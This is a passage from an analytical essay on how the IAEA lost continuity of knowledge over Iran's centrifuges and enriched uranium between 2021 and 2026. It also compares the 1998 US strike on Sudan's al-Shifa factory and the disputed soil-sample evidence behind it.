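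Iran stopped the extra measures on 23 February 2021. Two days earlier, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, had negotiated a temporary arrangement under which the Agency's cameras and instruments would keep recording, but Iran would hold the recordings. If the deal was revived, the Agency could use them to fill the gap in its records. Inspectors kept regular access to the enrichment plants under the ordinary safeguards agreement, though they no longer had the right to enter every day.

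### From Natanz to Karaj

On 11 April 2021 an attack hit the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran barred inspectors for a limited period from the area between the cascades, the groups of linked centrifuges, citing safety and security. Six days after the attack it began to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, far above the 20 per cent it had reached in January. The Agency's report gives no reason, but the timing suggests retaliation, although the December law had already required Iran's atomic energy organisation to supply uranium enriched above 20 per cent for any peaceful use that needed it. Inspectors verified the new production on the day it started, and samples they took soon afterwards showed enrichment of up to 63 per cent. The attack may therefore have pushed Iran closer to bomb material, but inspectors could still verify the enrichment.

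The attack at Karaj on 23 June did far more harm to monitoring. The workshop there made rotor tubes and bellows, and four IAEA cameras were recording the work. Iran took down all four. When inspectors were able to examine them on 4 September, one had been destroyed and another was badly damaged. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, and the IAEA asked Iran to find them.

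The temporary arrangement for the rest of the equipment had expired on 24 June, the day after the attack, and Iran did not answer the Agency's letters about extending it. Instruments that do not send their data to Vienna need servicing at least every three months, and that period ended in late August. On 12 September, days after two critical IAEA reports, Grossi and Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media. Russia had arranged the deal with American approval, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021).

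Inspectors then serviced their equipment everywhere except Karaj, where Iran turned them away on 26 September, the IAEA reported that day. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, inspectors tried twice more in October without success, while reports suggested that production had resumed.

Iranian officials gave different reasons for keeping cameras out. Eslami said they were unnecessary because the other parties had not kept their commitments (Karimi and Debre 2021, *Iran's Nuclear Chief Admits Removal Of Damaged IAEA Cameras*). Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's envoy to the Agency, argued that Karaj was still under a security and judicial investigation. He added, in a post reproduced by EA WorldView (2021), that Iran's decisions on monitoring equipment were political and that the Agency was not entitled to it. Iran also alleged, without offering evidence,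 that the attackers had used the IAEA's cameras to plan the sabotage, which the Agency denied (Gambrell 2021, *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site*).

Eslami's reason would have applied to every workshop with a camera, yet Iran had just let inspectors service the others. The attack therefore probably explains why Iran singled out Karaj. A government that had suffered sabotage might well have feared that the cameras were leaking information, and the agreement reached in December addressed that fear. According to the IAEA (2021), it gave Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera to examine before it installed replacements. Outside pressure also helped, since the United States had threatened to call a special Board meeting if the dispute continued into the new year.

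Inspectors installed new cameras at Karaj that month, but Iran soon moved the work elsewhere. On 19 January 2022 it told the Agency that it would make rotor tubes and bellows at Esfahan, according to the Lebanese outlet Sawt Beirut International. Iran moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, where they were at first under IAEA seal. It let the Agency put cameras in new workshops at both sites but kept the recordings. Gharibabadi said the Agency would not get the recordings until Iran resumed its commitments under the deal, according to the research organisation Crisis Group.

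### The Board's censure and the last cameras

In June 2022 the Agency's Board criticised Iran over nuclear material that inspectors had found at three undeclared sites. Iran then demanded that the Agency remove the 27 cameras and other monitoring devices it had installed for the deal, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2022). Inspectors took them down between 9 and 11 June, together with the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. They left the equipment and existing recordings in Iran under seal. Cameras needed for ordinary safeguards stayed in place.

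Grossi's report on the removal, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), also distinguishes the damage done at Karaj from the damage the removal would do. Because of the data lost at Karaj, the Agency could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge of rotor and bellows production since February 2021, or be certain that Karaj had produced nothing before the new cameras were installed. But the surviving recordings would still have let it check whether Iran's future declarations were plausible. Grossi thought this might remain possible if his staff could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks.

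Iran did not allow it. By September more than 12 weeks had passed, and the IAEA said a repair would now require Iran to hand over all its records and accept additional inspections. The Agency would also have to establish whether the sealed recordings were complete. Even if all this went well, it expected considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges Iran had.

### What inspectors could no longer count

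The IAEA concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that this "will not be possible to restore". It issued the report on 31 May, two weeks before the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants. The report also lists when inspectors last checked each part of the programme.

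| What the Agency monitored | Last checked, as of 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow | 27 and 28 May 2025 |
| Stocks of uranium and fuel | 17 May 2025 |
| Continuous measurement of enrichment at Natanz | June 2022, with Iran holding the data from February 2021 |
| Production of centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |
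| Heavy-water production | February 2021 |

Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the declared plants. Just before the bombing there were more than 20,000 of them in 125 cascades, according to Rauf. What they could not know was whether Iran had built others and kept them elsewhere. The accounting resembles the material balance for uranium:

centrifuges unaccounted for = opening stock + production − breakages − installed − in storage

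Suppose, with invented figures, that Iran starts with 10,000 centrifuges, declares that it has made 12,000 more and reports 1,000 broken. Inspectors should then find 21,000. If the factories actually made 12,500, inspectors could still find 21,000, and the other 500 could be anywhere. Only a record of production would reveal the difference, and from February 2021 the Agency had no such record. The factories were making many centrifuges in those years. The main plant at Natanz had 38 cascades in August 2021 and 101 in May 2025.

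A few hundred missing centrifuges could matter a great deal. In early 2025 Iran used up to 350 of its advanced IR-6 machines at Fordow to produce more than 34 kilograms of 60 per cent enriched uranium a month, a rate that would yield one significant quantity in about five weeks. But those machines started with uranium already enriched to 20 per cent, and inspectors were still checking that stock. Without it, a secret plant would have had to start from ore concentrate, which inspectors no longer tracked, and do much more enrichment. As long as inspectors could account for the uranium they still monitored, the missing centrifuge count was a serious gap in their knowledge but did not give Iran a direct route to a bomb. Rauf notes that the Agency had found no credible signs of an active, undeclared weapons programme.

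### How much of the loss was due to sabotage

Iran would probably have ended the extra inspections even without any sabotage. The law tied them to sanctions that the United States did not lift in time, and the final removal of cameras followed a censure, not an attack. The sabotage directly caused two gaps in the Karaj record, the missing footage from one camera and about six months in which the workshop had no working camera. These gaps ruled out a full reconstruction of the centrifuge count, but the partial check that Grossi still hoped for in June 2022 became impossible only after Iran removed the remaining equipment.

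The sabotage's indirect effect on verification is harder to judge. In 2021 and 2022 Iran and the other parties were negotiating to revive the deal, and a revival would have brought back the cameras and released the recordings. The dispute over Karaj threatened those talks for months. If the sabotage contributed to their failure, it deprived the inspectors of far more than one workshop's records. But the talks survived the Karaj dispute, and the disagreement over sanctions would have been hard to settle anyway.

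Iran also used monitoring as a bargaining tool throughout. It kept recordings that the Agency wanted and promised to hand them over in exchange for sanctions relief. It made concessions in September and December 2021, when the Board might have acted against it, but removed the cameras when the Board did act in June 2022. Saddam Hussein had responded similarly in 1998, first to the threat of air strikes and then to their use.

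The extra access was useful for this purpose because Iran regarded it as voluntary. Iran could remove a camera from a centrifuge workshop and still claim to be honouring its safeguards agreement, whereas expelling inspectors from Natanz would have openly breached it. The sabotage did not lead Iran to expel them. Inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants in May 2025, four years after the attack on Karaj, and lost that access only when the bombing began in June.

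## Iran, 2025 and 2026: bombed enrichment plants and uranium that cannot be accounted for

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. By early December 2026 no inspector had entered any of the bombed plants, and the IAEA could not say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was or how much of it was left. Before the attacks Iran had enough of it for about ten nuclear weapons. By 2022 inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had, but they could still account for its uranium until the bombing.

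### Iran's programme on 12 June 2025

Inspectors were visiting Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA lists visits to a fuel plant at Isfahan on 9 June, the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June. The declared plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges.

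The IAEA estimated Iran's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June at 9,874.9 kilograms. Most of it was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. Of that, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to 60 per cent; weapons usually need about 90 per cent. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) adds that inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, or about 98 per cent of the baseline for this material. The other eight kilograms were an estimate.

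On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The Board also concluded that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material.

That day Iran told the Agency that it planned to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. It also planned to install more advanced centrifuges in six cascades at Fordow and to produce more uranium enriched to 20 per cent there. Iran was expanding its programme but still giving inspectors notice. It agreed to let them see the new plant the next day.

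### The strikes and the suspension law

The bombing lasted until 24 June. It destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz and apparently hit the underground enrichment halls there directly. The IAEA expects that Fordow suffered "very significant damage". The strikes also damaged four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel, and hit centrifuge workshops in Isfahan, Tehran and Karaj. The IAEA worked this out from commercial satellite images.

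On the first day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has not told the Agency whether it moved any material.

Accounts differ on why the inspectors left. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a newsletter article from Savage Minds, states that Iran asked them to go because the IAEA had not formally condemned the attacks. The IAEA says it stopped field work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had itself decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's account is more reliable on this point because the decision was its own and it reported that decision to its Board within three months.

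Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency while the inspectors were leaving. Its parliament voted for the suspension on 25 June, UN News (2025) reported, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it into law on 2 July. The suspension lasts until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides that certain conditions have been met. Grossi answered that no domestic law could suspend a safeguards agreement. By then bombs no longer endangered the inspectors, but the law gave Iran a reason to keep them out.

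### The enrichment plant no inspector has seen

The IAEA had arranged to examine the new Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 13 June 2025, but it cancelled the visit because the attacks began that day. In February 2026 the Agency asked to carry out the visit. Iran replied only that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

The Agency then offered to start by examining the design documents at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). This would not have exposed anyone to unexploded bombs or toxic gas, but it has not taken place either.

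In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) also reports that diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, although one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

The plant may be an empty hall. In its letter of 12 June 2025, Iran said it intended to establish the plant, and nobody outside Iran has reported seeing centrifuges there. But the Agency confirmed in February 2026 that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in the Isfahan tunnels. If the diplomats are right, the uranium and a place to enrich it further may be in the same complex.

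Iran's uncounted centrifuges became more dangerous once nobody was checking its uranium. Most of the effort in enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into the early stages, so a hidden plant that started with 60 per cent enriched uranium could be much smaller than one that started with natural uranium.

### From Cairo to a second war

Inspectors returned to Iran at the end of August 2025, but only to the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an arrangement in Cairo that set out procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities and material. Iran was to report on the bombed plants and the uranium in them. The two sides could then discuss how inspectors would check the report.

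The arrangement came under pressure almost at once because the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal were about to return. Iran's security council had warned that it would stop implementing the arrangement after any hostile act, including restored sanctions, according to Particle News' *IAEA Presses Iran Framework as Tehran Submits Attack‑Ban Resolution*. The sanctions took effect again on 28 September. By mid-November Iran had publicly declared the arrangement void and had taken no steps to implement it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board demanded a precise account of Iran's nuclear material, and Iran formally terminated the arrangement the same day.

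Although the sanctions dispute helped to end the plan for the bombed plants, inspections of undamaged facilities expanded that autumn and winter. By mid-February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the June strikes had not damaged. The thirteenth, a power station in the early stages of construction, held no nuclear material.

In a letter of 29 January 2026, Grossi's staff warned Iran that without reports and access the Agency could not conclude that all declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its obligations depend on the threats being removed.

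American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with Grossi present as an adviser on verification. Technical talks were due to follow in Vienna in the week of 2 March. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections there for the second time in nine months.

### Which nuclear sites the 2026 war hit

ABNA, an Iranian news outlet, states in ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* that the enrichment sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were all struck twice, in June 2025 and January 2026. The IAEA report of 4 June 2026 supports only part of this. It dates the second round of attacks from 28 February and describes damage at three places:

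- **Natanz:** satellite images from early March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant, and later ones showed damage to other buildings on the site that had no nuclear use.
- **Khondab:** the plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, suffered severe damage in late March.
- **Bushehr:** Iran reported attacks on the site on four dates in March and April, and images showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

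The Agency recorded no new strike on Fordow or the Isfahan tunnels. It had no inspectors in Iran, so it may have missed minor damage at either site, but a second attack on the scale of June 2025 would have been hard to miss in satellite images.

The heavy fighting in the second war ended in April. The new bomb damage probably made little difference to accounting for the uranium, since inspectors had already been shut out of Natanz for eight months. The greater loss was of access to the undamaged sites. Iran had reopened nearly all of them to inspectors by February, but after the war it let them back only into Bushehr.

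### The June memorandum and the referral to the Security Council

Inspectors worked at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June 2026. On 17 June President Donald Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on ending the war. A final agreement was to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision, according to the IAEA report of 13 November. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that, a week after the signing, Grossi said inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the details. But Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

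Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July, after three weeks. On 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped honouring its commitments and that Iran was taking countermeasures. That summer Iran did not admit inspectors even to the Tehran Research Reactor and a nearby laboratory, both undamaged, despite repeated notice from the Agency.

The Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 but did not refer the case to the Security Council at that meeting or the next four. It did so on 9 September 2026, over Russian and Chinese objections, in the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, argued that more time was unlikely to change Iran's course and that the Agency's statute obliged the Board to report the case. Russia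 and China both have a veto in the Security Council, which took no action after the Board referred Syria in 2011.

Grossi tried a different approach when he briefed the Council on 27 October. He called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), but also suggested returning to the Cairo arrangement and offered to take account of Iran's legitimate security concerns. Iran replied on 3 November that Trump was still openly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. In his report ten days later, Grossi asked for "incremental steps", while Iran ruled out regular monitoring in the present circumstances.

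### How much inspection there has been since June 2025

Accounts of inspections in Iran can differ and still be right, depending on the months they cover. Some suggest that inspections stopped altogether in June 2025, while others describe inspectors at work across the country. The following record comes from the IAEA's reports and the four governments' statement.

| Period | Inspections |
|---|---|
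| 13 June to late August 2025 | none |
| End of August 2025 | Bushehr |
| October and November 2025 | three inspections at Bushehr and seven at four other facilities in Tehran |
| Mid-November 2025 to mid-February 2026 | five more undamaged facilities, including a waste store at Karaj, and a smaller location in Tehran |
| 28 February to end of May 2026 | none |
| 1 to 3 June 2026 | Bushehr |
| Rest of June to early September 2026 | none |
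| September and October 2026 | Bushehr only |

Inspectors did not visit any bombed nuclear facility in any of these periods. They worked thoroughly at the Bushehr power station, where in the autumn of 2026 they fully checked the material and prepared to verify spent fuel before Iran moves it to dry storage. But the uranium that worried the Board was not there. Iran's safeguards agreement still led to inspections, as Iraq's had after Osirak, though not at the sites where they were most needed.

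### One weapon's worth is a tenth of the stock

Grossi has said that the 60 per cent uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to an Associated Press report carried by CFJC Today, *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Using the Agency's own significant quantities gives nearly the same number. The table applies them to all of Iran's uranium hexafluoride. The last two columns are upper limits because the Agency lists each part of the stock as enriched "up to" a certain level.

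| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |

The 60 per cent uranium makes up less than a twentieth of the weight, but more than three-fifths of the significant quantities. It is also the closest to weapons grade, so inspectors have to account for nearly all of it. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and at 60 per cent enrichment that corresponds to

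25 kg ÷ 0.6 = 41.7 kg of uranium

If inspectors returned, found nine-tenths of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium and matched every container to their old records, they would still be missing 44 kilograms, enough for about one weapon. The shortfall would be the same whether they found the rest in storage or under rubble.

Iran might report the missing tenth as destroyed. If debris is as hard to measure as stored waste, with an error of 25 per cent, the error would reach one significant quantity once debris contained about 167 kilograms of the stock, less than two-fifths of the total. Intact cylinders would be far easier to check against the June 2025 inventory.

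Much of the stock probably survived intact, which is encouraging. Diplomats told reporters that the strikes had hit the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels but seemed to have left the complex largely unharmed, according to The Jerusalem Post. Grossi said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the stock was still where it had been a year earlier (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). If so, inspectors could still repair the accounts by counting the cylinders, with Iran's consent, though Iran could also use the material in them.

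The Agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Its check of Iran's stock was overdue by the end of July 2025. By the November 2026 report, the Agency had not checked the stock for 17 months.

### What satellites can see

Grossi said in October 2026 that the Agency had seen no repair of the damaged sites. This is useful evidence that the big enrichment plants have not been rebuilt, because rebuilding them would probably involve cranes, lorries and months of work in the open. It is much weaker evidence about whether the uranium has been moved, because uranium can be carried in small cylinders and stored indoors.

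The activity satellites detected was ambiguous. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but said it could not confirm the purpose without access. A January image showed a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz, which left satellites less able to see inside. The roof might be the start of repairs, or it might hide the recovery of equipment from the ruins.

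Airbus satellite images also showed a lorry taking 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan, according to a summary by Particle News. Nobody has publicly established what they held. If they held Iran's whole stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, two of them would contain enough for a weapon. A satellite passing overhead an hour later would have missed the delivery, and it could not have shown whether two containers left the following night.

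Outside analysts face the same limits. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso reviewed the bombed sites five months after the June war, along with two important sites that the attackers had not bombed, including a complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. Analysts can watch a site they already suspect, but they have to learn of a new one some other way, perhaps from an informer. The US State Department has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work.

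### Iran's case against readmitting inspectors

Iran argues that inspections would help the United States and Israel plan the next attack. Iranian officials have accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to both countries, and according to ABNA, Tehran believes nothing would prevent anyone from using the inspectors' findings to identify new targets. Iran has also criticised the American reward as an invitation to inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to Iran in November 2026 that his staff would protect confidential information.

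No public evidence shows that inspection data guided the strikes of 2025 or 2026, but Iran has good reasons to be wary of inspections. UNSCOM's records helped the planners of Desert Fox. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA Board's finding in June 2025, and the second war began the day after the Agency's report of 27 February 2026, which named the Isfahan tunnels as a store of 60 per cent uranium. The timing does not show that the reports caused the attacks, since governments prepare such operations well in advance and the Agency recorded no new strike on the tunnels. But admitting inspectors did not protect Iran. When the bombing resumed, Iran had just let them into the last of its undamaged facilities that held nuclear material, and it was negotiating with the United States.

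On 29 November Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the Agency could not demand inspections of threatened sites while unwilling to condemn military attacks on them. He said Iran had no objection in principle to readmitting inspectors everywhere, according to Savage Minds. He also defended building nuclear sites underground as protection against American and Israeli attack (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)).

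Grossi had partly done what Eslami wanted. On the first day of the June 2025 strikes, he reminded the Board of resolutions that treat attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law, and said nobody should ever attack such facilities. He did not formally condemn Israel or the United States. The Security Council had condemned Israel by name after the 1981 attack on Osirak, so Iran's request had a precedent, though from a different body.

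Iran's argument is weakest on where inspectors may go. Iran says attackers hit the Bushehr site four times in 2026, yet inspectors were back there within six weeks of the last reported attack. It refused them access to the Tehran Research Reactor, which the June strikes had missed. Iran evidently considers more than whether a site has been attacked when it decides on access. It may want to protect its uranium from bombs, preserve the uranium's value in negotiations, or both. Araghchi said on 21 November that giving up the uranium was a "red line", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026).

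### The Western reply

At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle currently prevented access to the bombed facilities, and said inspectors had long been ready to return.

The main obstacle is political. Digging out damaged halls would be slow and dangerous, but Iran could hand over an inventory, say where the Isfahan plant is and open an undamaged laboratory without clearing any rubble. It has done none of these things. The legal argument for inspections is also strong, because the safeguards agreement remains in force. An editorial in The Jewish Press also points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause suspending inspections until the IAEA makes a political statement.

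The events of June 2025 are hard to reconcile with the same editorial's claim that transparency is "the surest protection against attack". Inspectors had been inside Fordow three days before Israel's campaign began, and Iran had invited them to a new plant. Iran had obstructed them elsewhere for years, but a government in its position could reasonably doubt that more access would have stopped the bombing.

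The United States, one of the four governments, also took part in both campaigns and was still threatening a third. This makes it harder for Washington to offer the assurance Iran says it wants, though it does not cancel Iran's obligations. Trump suggested in November that he no longer needed a deal. Iran refuses to negotiate over its nuclear programme until the war is formally over, and also wants reparations and an end to a naval blockade.

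### Enrichment lost and knowledge lost

Supporters of the strikes can point to a great deal of destroyed capacity. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Inspectors cannot confirm this, but it fits the satellite evidence. Early in 2025 Fordow was producing about 34 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent each month. At that rate, it would have added some 580 kilograms by November 2026, enough for about 14 more weapons. Iran would first have needed more 20 per cent uranium to feed the centrifuges, but on 12 June 2025 it told the Agency that it was about to make some.

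Without the strikes, Iran might now have about a tonne of 60 per cent uranium under regular inspection. Instead it has up to 441 kilograms that nobody outside Iran has checked since June 2025. The larger stock would have let Iran build an arsenal faster once it decided to, but inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if cylinders went missing or a declared plant began making weapons-grade material. That warning would have been of little use unless a government was prepared to act on it in time. With the smaller stock, Iran may need longer to make a weapon, but it could make substantial progress before anyone knew it had started.

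Critics of the strikes put more weight on that second danger. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), long a critic of Iran's programme, described a "near-total, ongoing loss of monitoring" a year after the first attacks. It blamed Iran's decision to suspend access. But Iran made that decision in the days after the bombing ended, and for the previous four years it had kept admitting inspectors to its enrichment plants despite sanctions, sabotage and repeated censure.

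Without a war, inspectors would more likely have kept some access to the enrichment plants, and with it a count of the uranium, than lost both. Iran might still have restricted inspections further. It had removed cameras after the Board's censure in 2022, and in 2025 it faced a finding of non-compliance and the return of UN sanctions within a few months. It could have answered by expelling the inspectors or leaving the treaty, but its first response to the finding was to announce more enrichment and invite the inspectors to see it. After the sanctions returned, it kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites for another five months, until the second war.

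## Strikes on dual-use sites: a Sudanese factory in 1998 and Gulf data centres in 2026

Governments disagreed about why Iran was enriching uranium, but nobody doubted that Natanz was an enrichment plant. At a dual-use site, which can serve both civilian and military purposes, governments may disagree even about what the site does, because they cannot tell from its outward appearance. Bombing the site may destroy the evidence that would show whether the attacker was right.

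In August 1998 the United States destroyed al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. It accused the factory of making an ingredient of nerve gas, but no independent inspectorate tested the accusation. In March 2026 Iran struck commercial data centres in the Gulf. It said the centres supported American military operations, but nobody has confirmed this.

### The attack on al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998 bombs at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed Osama bin Laden's network and on 20 August fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, where they killed one person. The next day the State Department said it was confident the factory was under Sudanese government control and helped produce chemical weapons agents, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Strikes Afghanistan and Sudan, Claims Sudanese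 Target CW-Related* (1998).

American officials soon admitted that they had not known the factory made medicines. Human Rights Watch (1998) noted in a letter to President Clinton that the officials had inferred it made none partly because its website listed no products. Yet in January 1998 the factory had won a $199,000 contract under a UN programme to supply Iraq with animal vaccine, though UN officials said it never delivered any. The American officials also had not known that the factory belonged to Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born Saudi businessman.

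Chemical weapons experts told the Los Angeles Times that a pharmaceutical plant can easily switch to weapons production and back. American intelligence officials, quoted by CBS News, said the Sudanese factory's medicines might have been a cover and that they had detected contacts between its officials and Iraqi chemical weapons experts. UNSCOM's inspectors also suspected that Iraq had moved some of its chemical work to Sudan. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sudan Link to Illegal Arms Long Suspected* (1998), the site that interested them was a smaller, more heavily guarded one elsewhere in Khartoum, and they had no means of getting into it.

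### The soil sample

The main physical evidence was soil that the CIA had secretly collected near the factory. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. One official said EMPTA had no commercial applications, but Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reports that an OPCW spokesperson disagreed. That objection is weakened by the lack of any documented product containing the chemical. Jonathan Tucker, an American chemical weapons specialist, thought that EMPTA from the site would be conclusive evidence that VX or its ingredients had been made or stored there.

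A greater difficulty is that EMPTA does not last. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that a European laboratory working for Idris added it to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2 per cent after five days. The CIA's sample had reportedly waited a month for analysis. If the chemical went on breaking down at the same rate, the share left after 30 days would be below

0.02^(30 ÷ 5) = 0.02⁶ ≈ 0.00000000006

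or less than one part in ten billion. A laboratory could have slowed the loss by freezing the soil or extracting the chemical soon after collection, but American officials released few details of how they had handled it. They never published the analysis either, so other chemists could not check it.

Even a reliable test result would have shown only that EMPTA had once been in that soil. Human Rights Watch pointed out that this was consistent with storage or production that had ended before the attack. Someone might also have spilled the chemical while transporting it past the factory.

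### Sudan asks for an investigation

Sudan had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect there. But in November 1997, nine months before the strike, Mustafa Osman Ismail, then a deputy minister, told Human Rights Watch that a UN mission was welcome to look for chemical weapons, provided it made "a clear declaration at the end that there is nothing there". Inspectors could not honestly promise that in advance, though he may have meant only that they should say so publicly if they found nothing.

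After the strike Sudan requested an inspection without that condition. With the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998), it sent the Security Council four documents denying the American claims. The Council met behind closed doors on 24 August and decided to take no action against the United States, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Monday, August 24, 1998*. On 25 August Ismail, by then foreign minister, repeated Sudan's request for an investigation. In late September the Council discussed an Arab draft resolution demanding an investigation, the Mail & Guardian's *UN discusses US bombing of Sudanese factory* (1998) reported. Sudan asked again in November and invited Britain to send its own mission. A British minister replied that the Council was the right place for such suggestions (Hansard (1998)), but the Council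 never sent anyone.

The United States opposed an investigation. When former president Jimmy Carter called for one in September, Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, dismissed the idea and said the grounds for the strike had been "overwhelming". Disarmament Diplomacy's *Doubts Cast in US Over Alleged Sudan CW-Precursor Factory* (1998) adds that the New York Times reported within days that several senior State Department and CIA officials thought the evidence had been insufficient.

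Washington had a respectable reason to hesitate, because inspectors might have found nothing in the ruins even if the accusation was true, and Sudan would have presented that as an acquittal. But by refusing, the United States also lost a chance to have other sites inspected. Human Rights Watch had urged Clinton to accept Sudan's offer and ask for OPCW inspections of other suspected sites at the same time. These included the Yarmouk military complex south of Khartoum, where Sudanese opposition groups alleged that the government stored chemical weapons for Iraq. Iran kept inspectors away from its damaged plants after the 2025 bombing, whereas Sudan wanted inspections and the United States refused them.

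### What chemists found in the ruins

Idris's lawyers commissioned the most thorough examination of the site. Thomas Tullius, head of the chemistry department at Boston University, designed and supervised the collection of 13 samples in late October 1998. Some came from open ground and others from rooms where debris had kept out some of the rain. One came from a septic tank that the missiles had left intact. Tullius described the tank as a historical record of what had gone down the factory's drains.

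The laboratory searched for EMPTA and for EMPA, the compound EMPTA breaks down into. *Experts Find No Arms Chemicals at Bombed Sudan Plant* (Risen and Johnston, 1999) reports that the laboratory found neither. The absence of EMPTA means little because two months had passed since the attack. The absence of EMPA is better evidence because EMPA lasts much longer. British scientists had found a very similar compound, left by sarin, in the soil of a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after a chemical attack. Rouhi therefore thinks EMPA can probably last for years.

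American officials replied that the bombing and the rains could have dispersed the evidence. Daniel Benjamin, who had worked on Clinton's National Security Council, later made the same argument in The New York Review of Books and added that firefighters had soaked the site. He also objected that Idris had paid for the work and that Tullius had never gone to Sudan or published his findings. These criticisms are fair, but the CIA had not published its analysis either. Rain and fire hoses might explain why the soil in the yard was clean, but they are a much weaker explanation for the clean septic tank.

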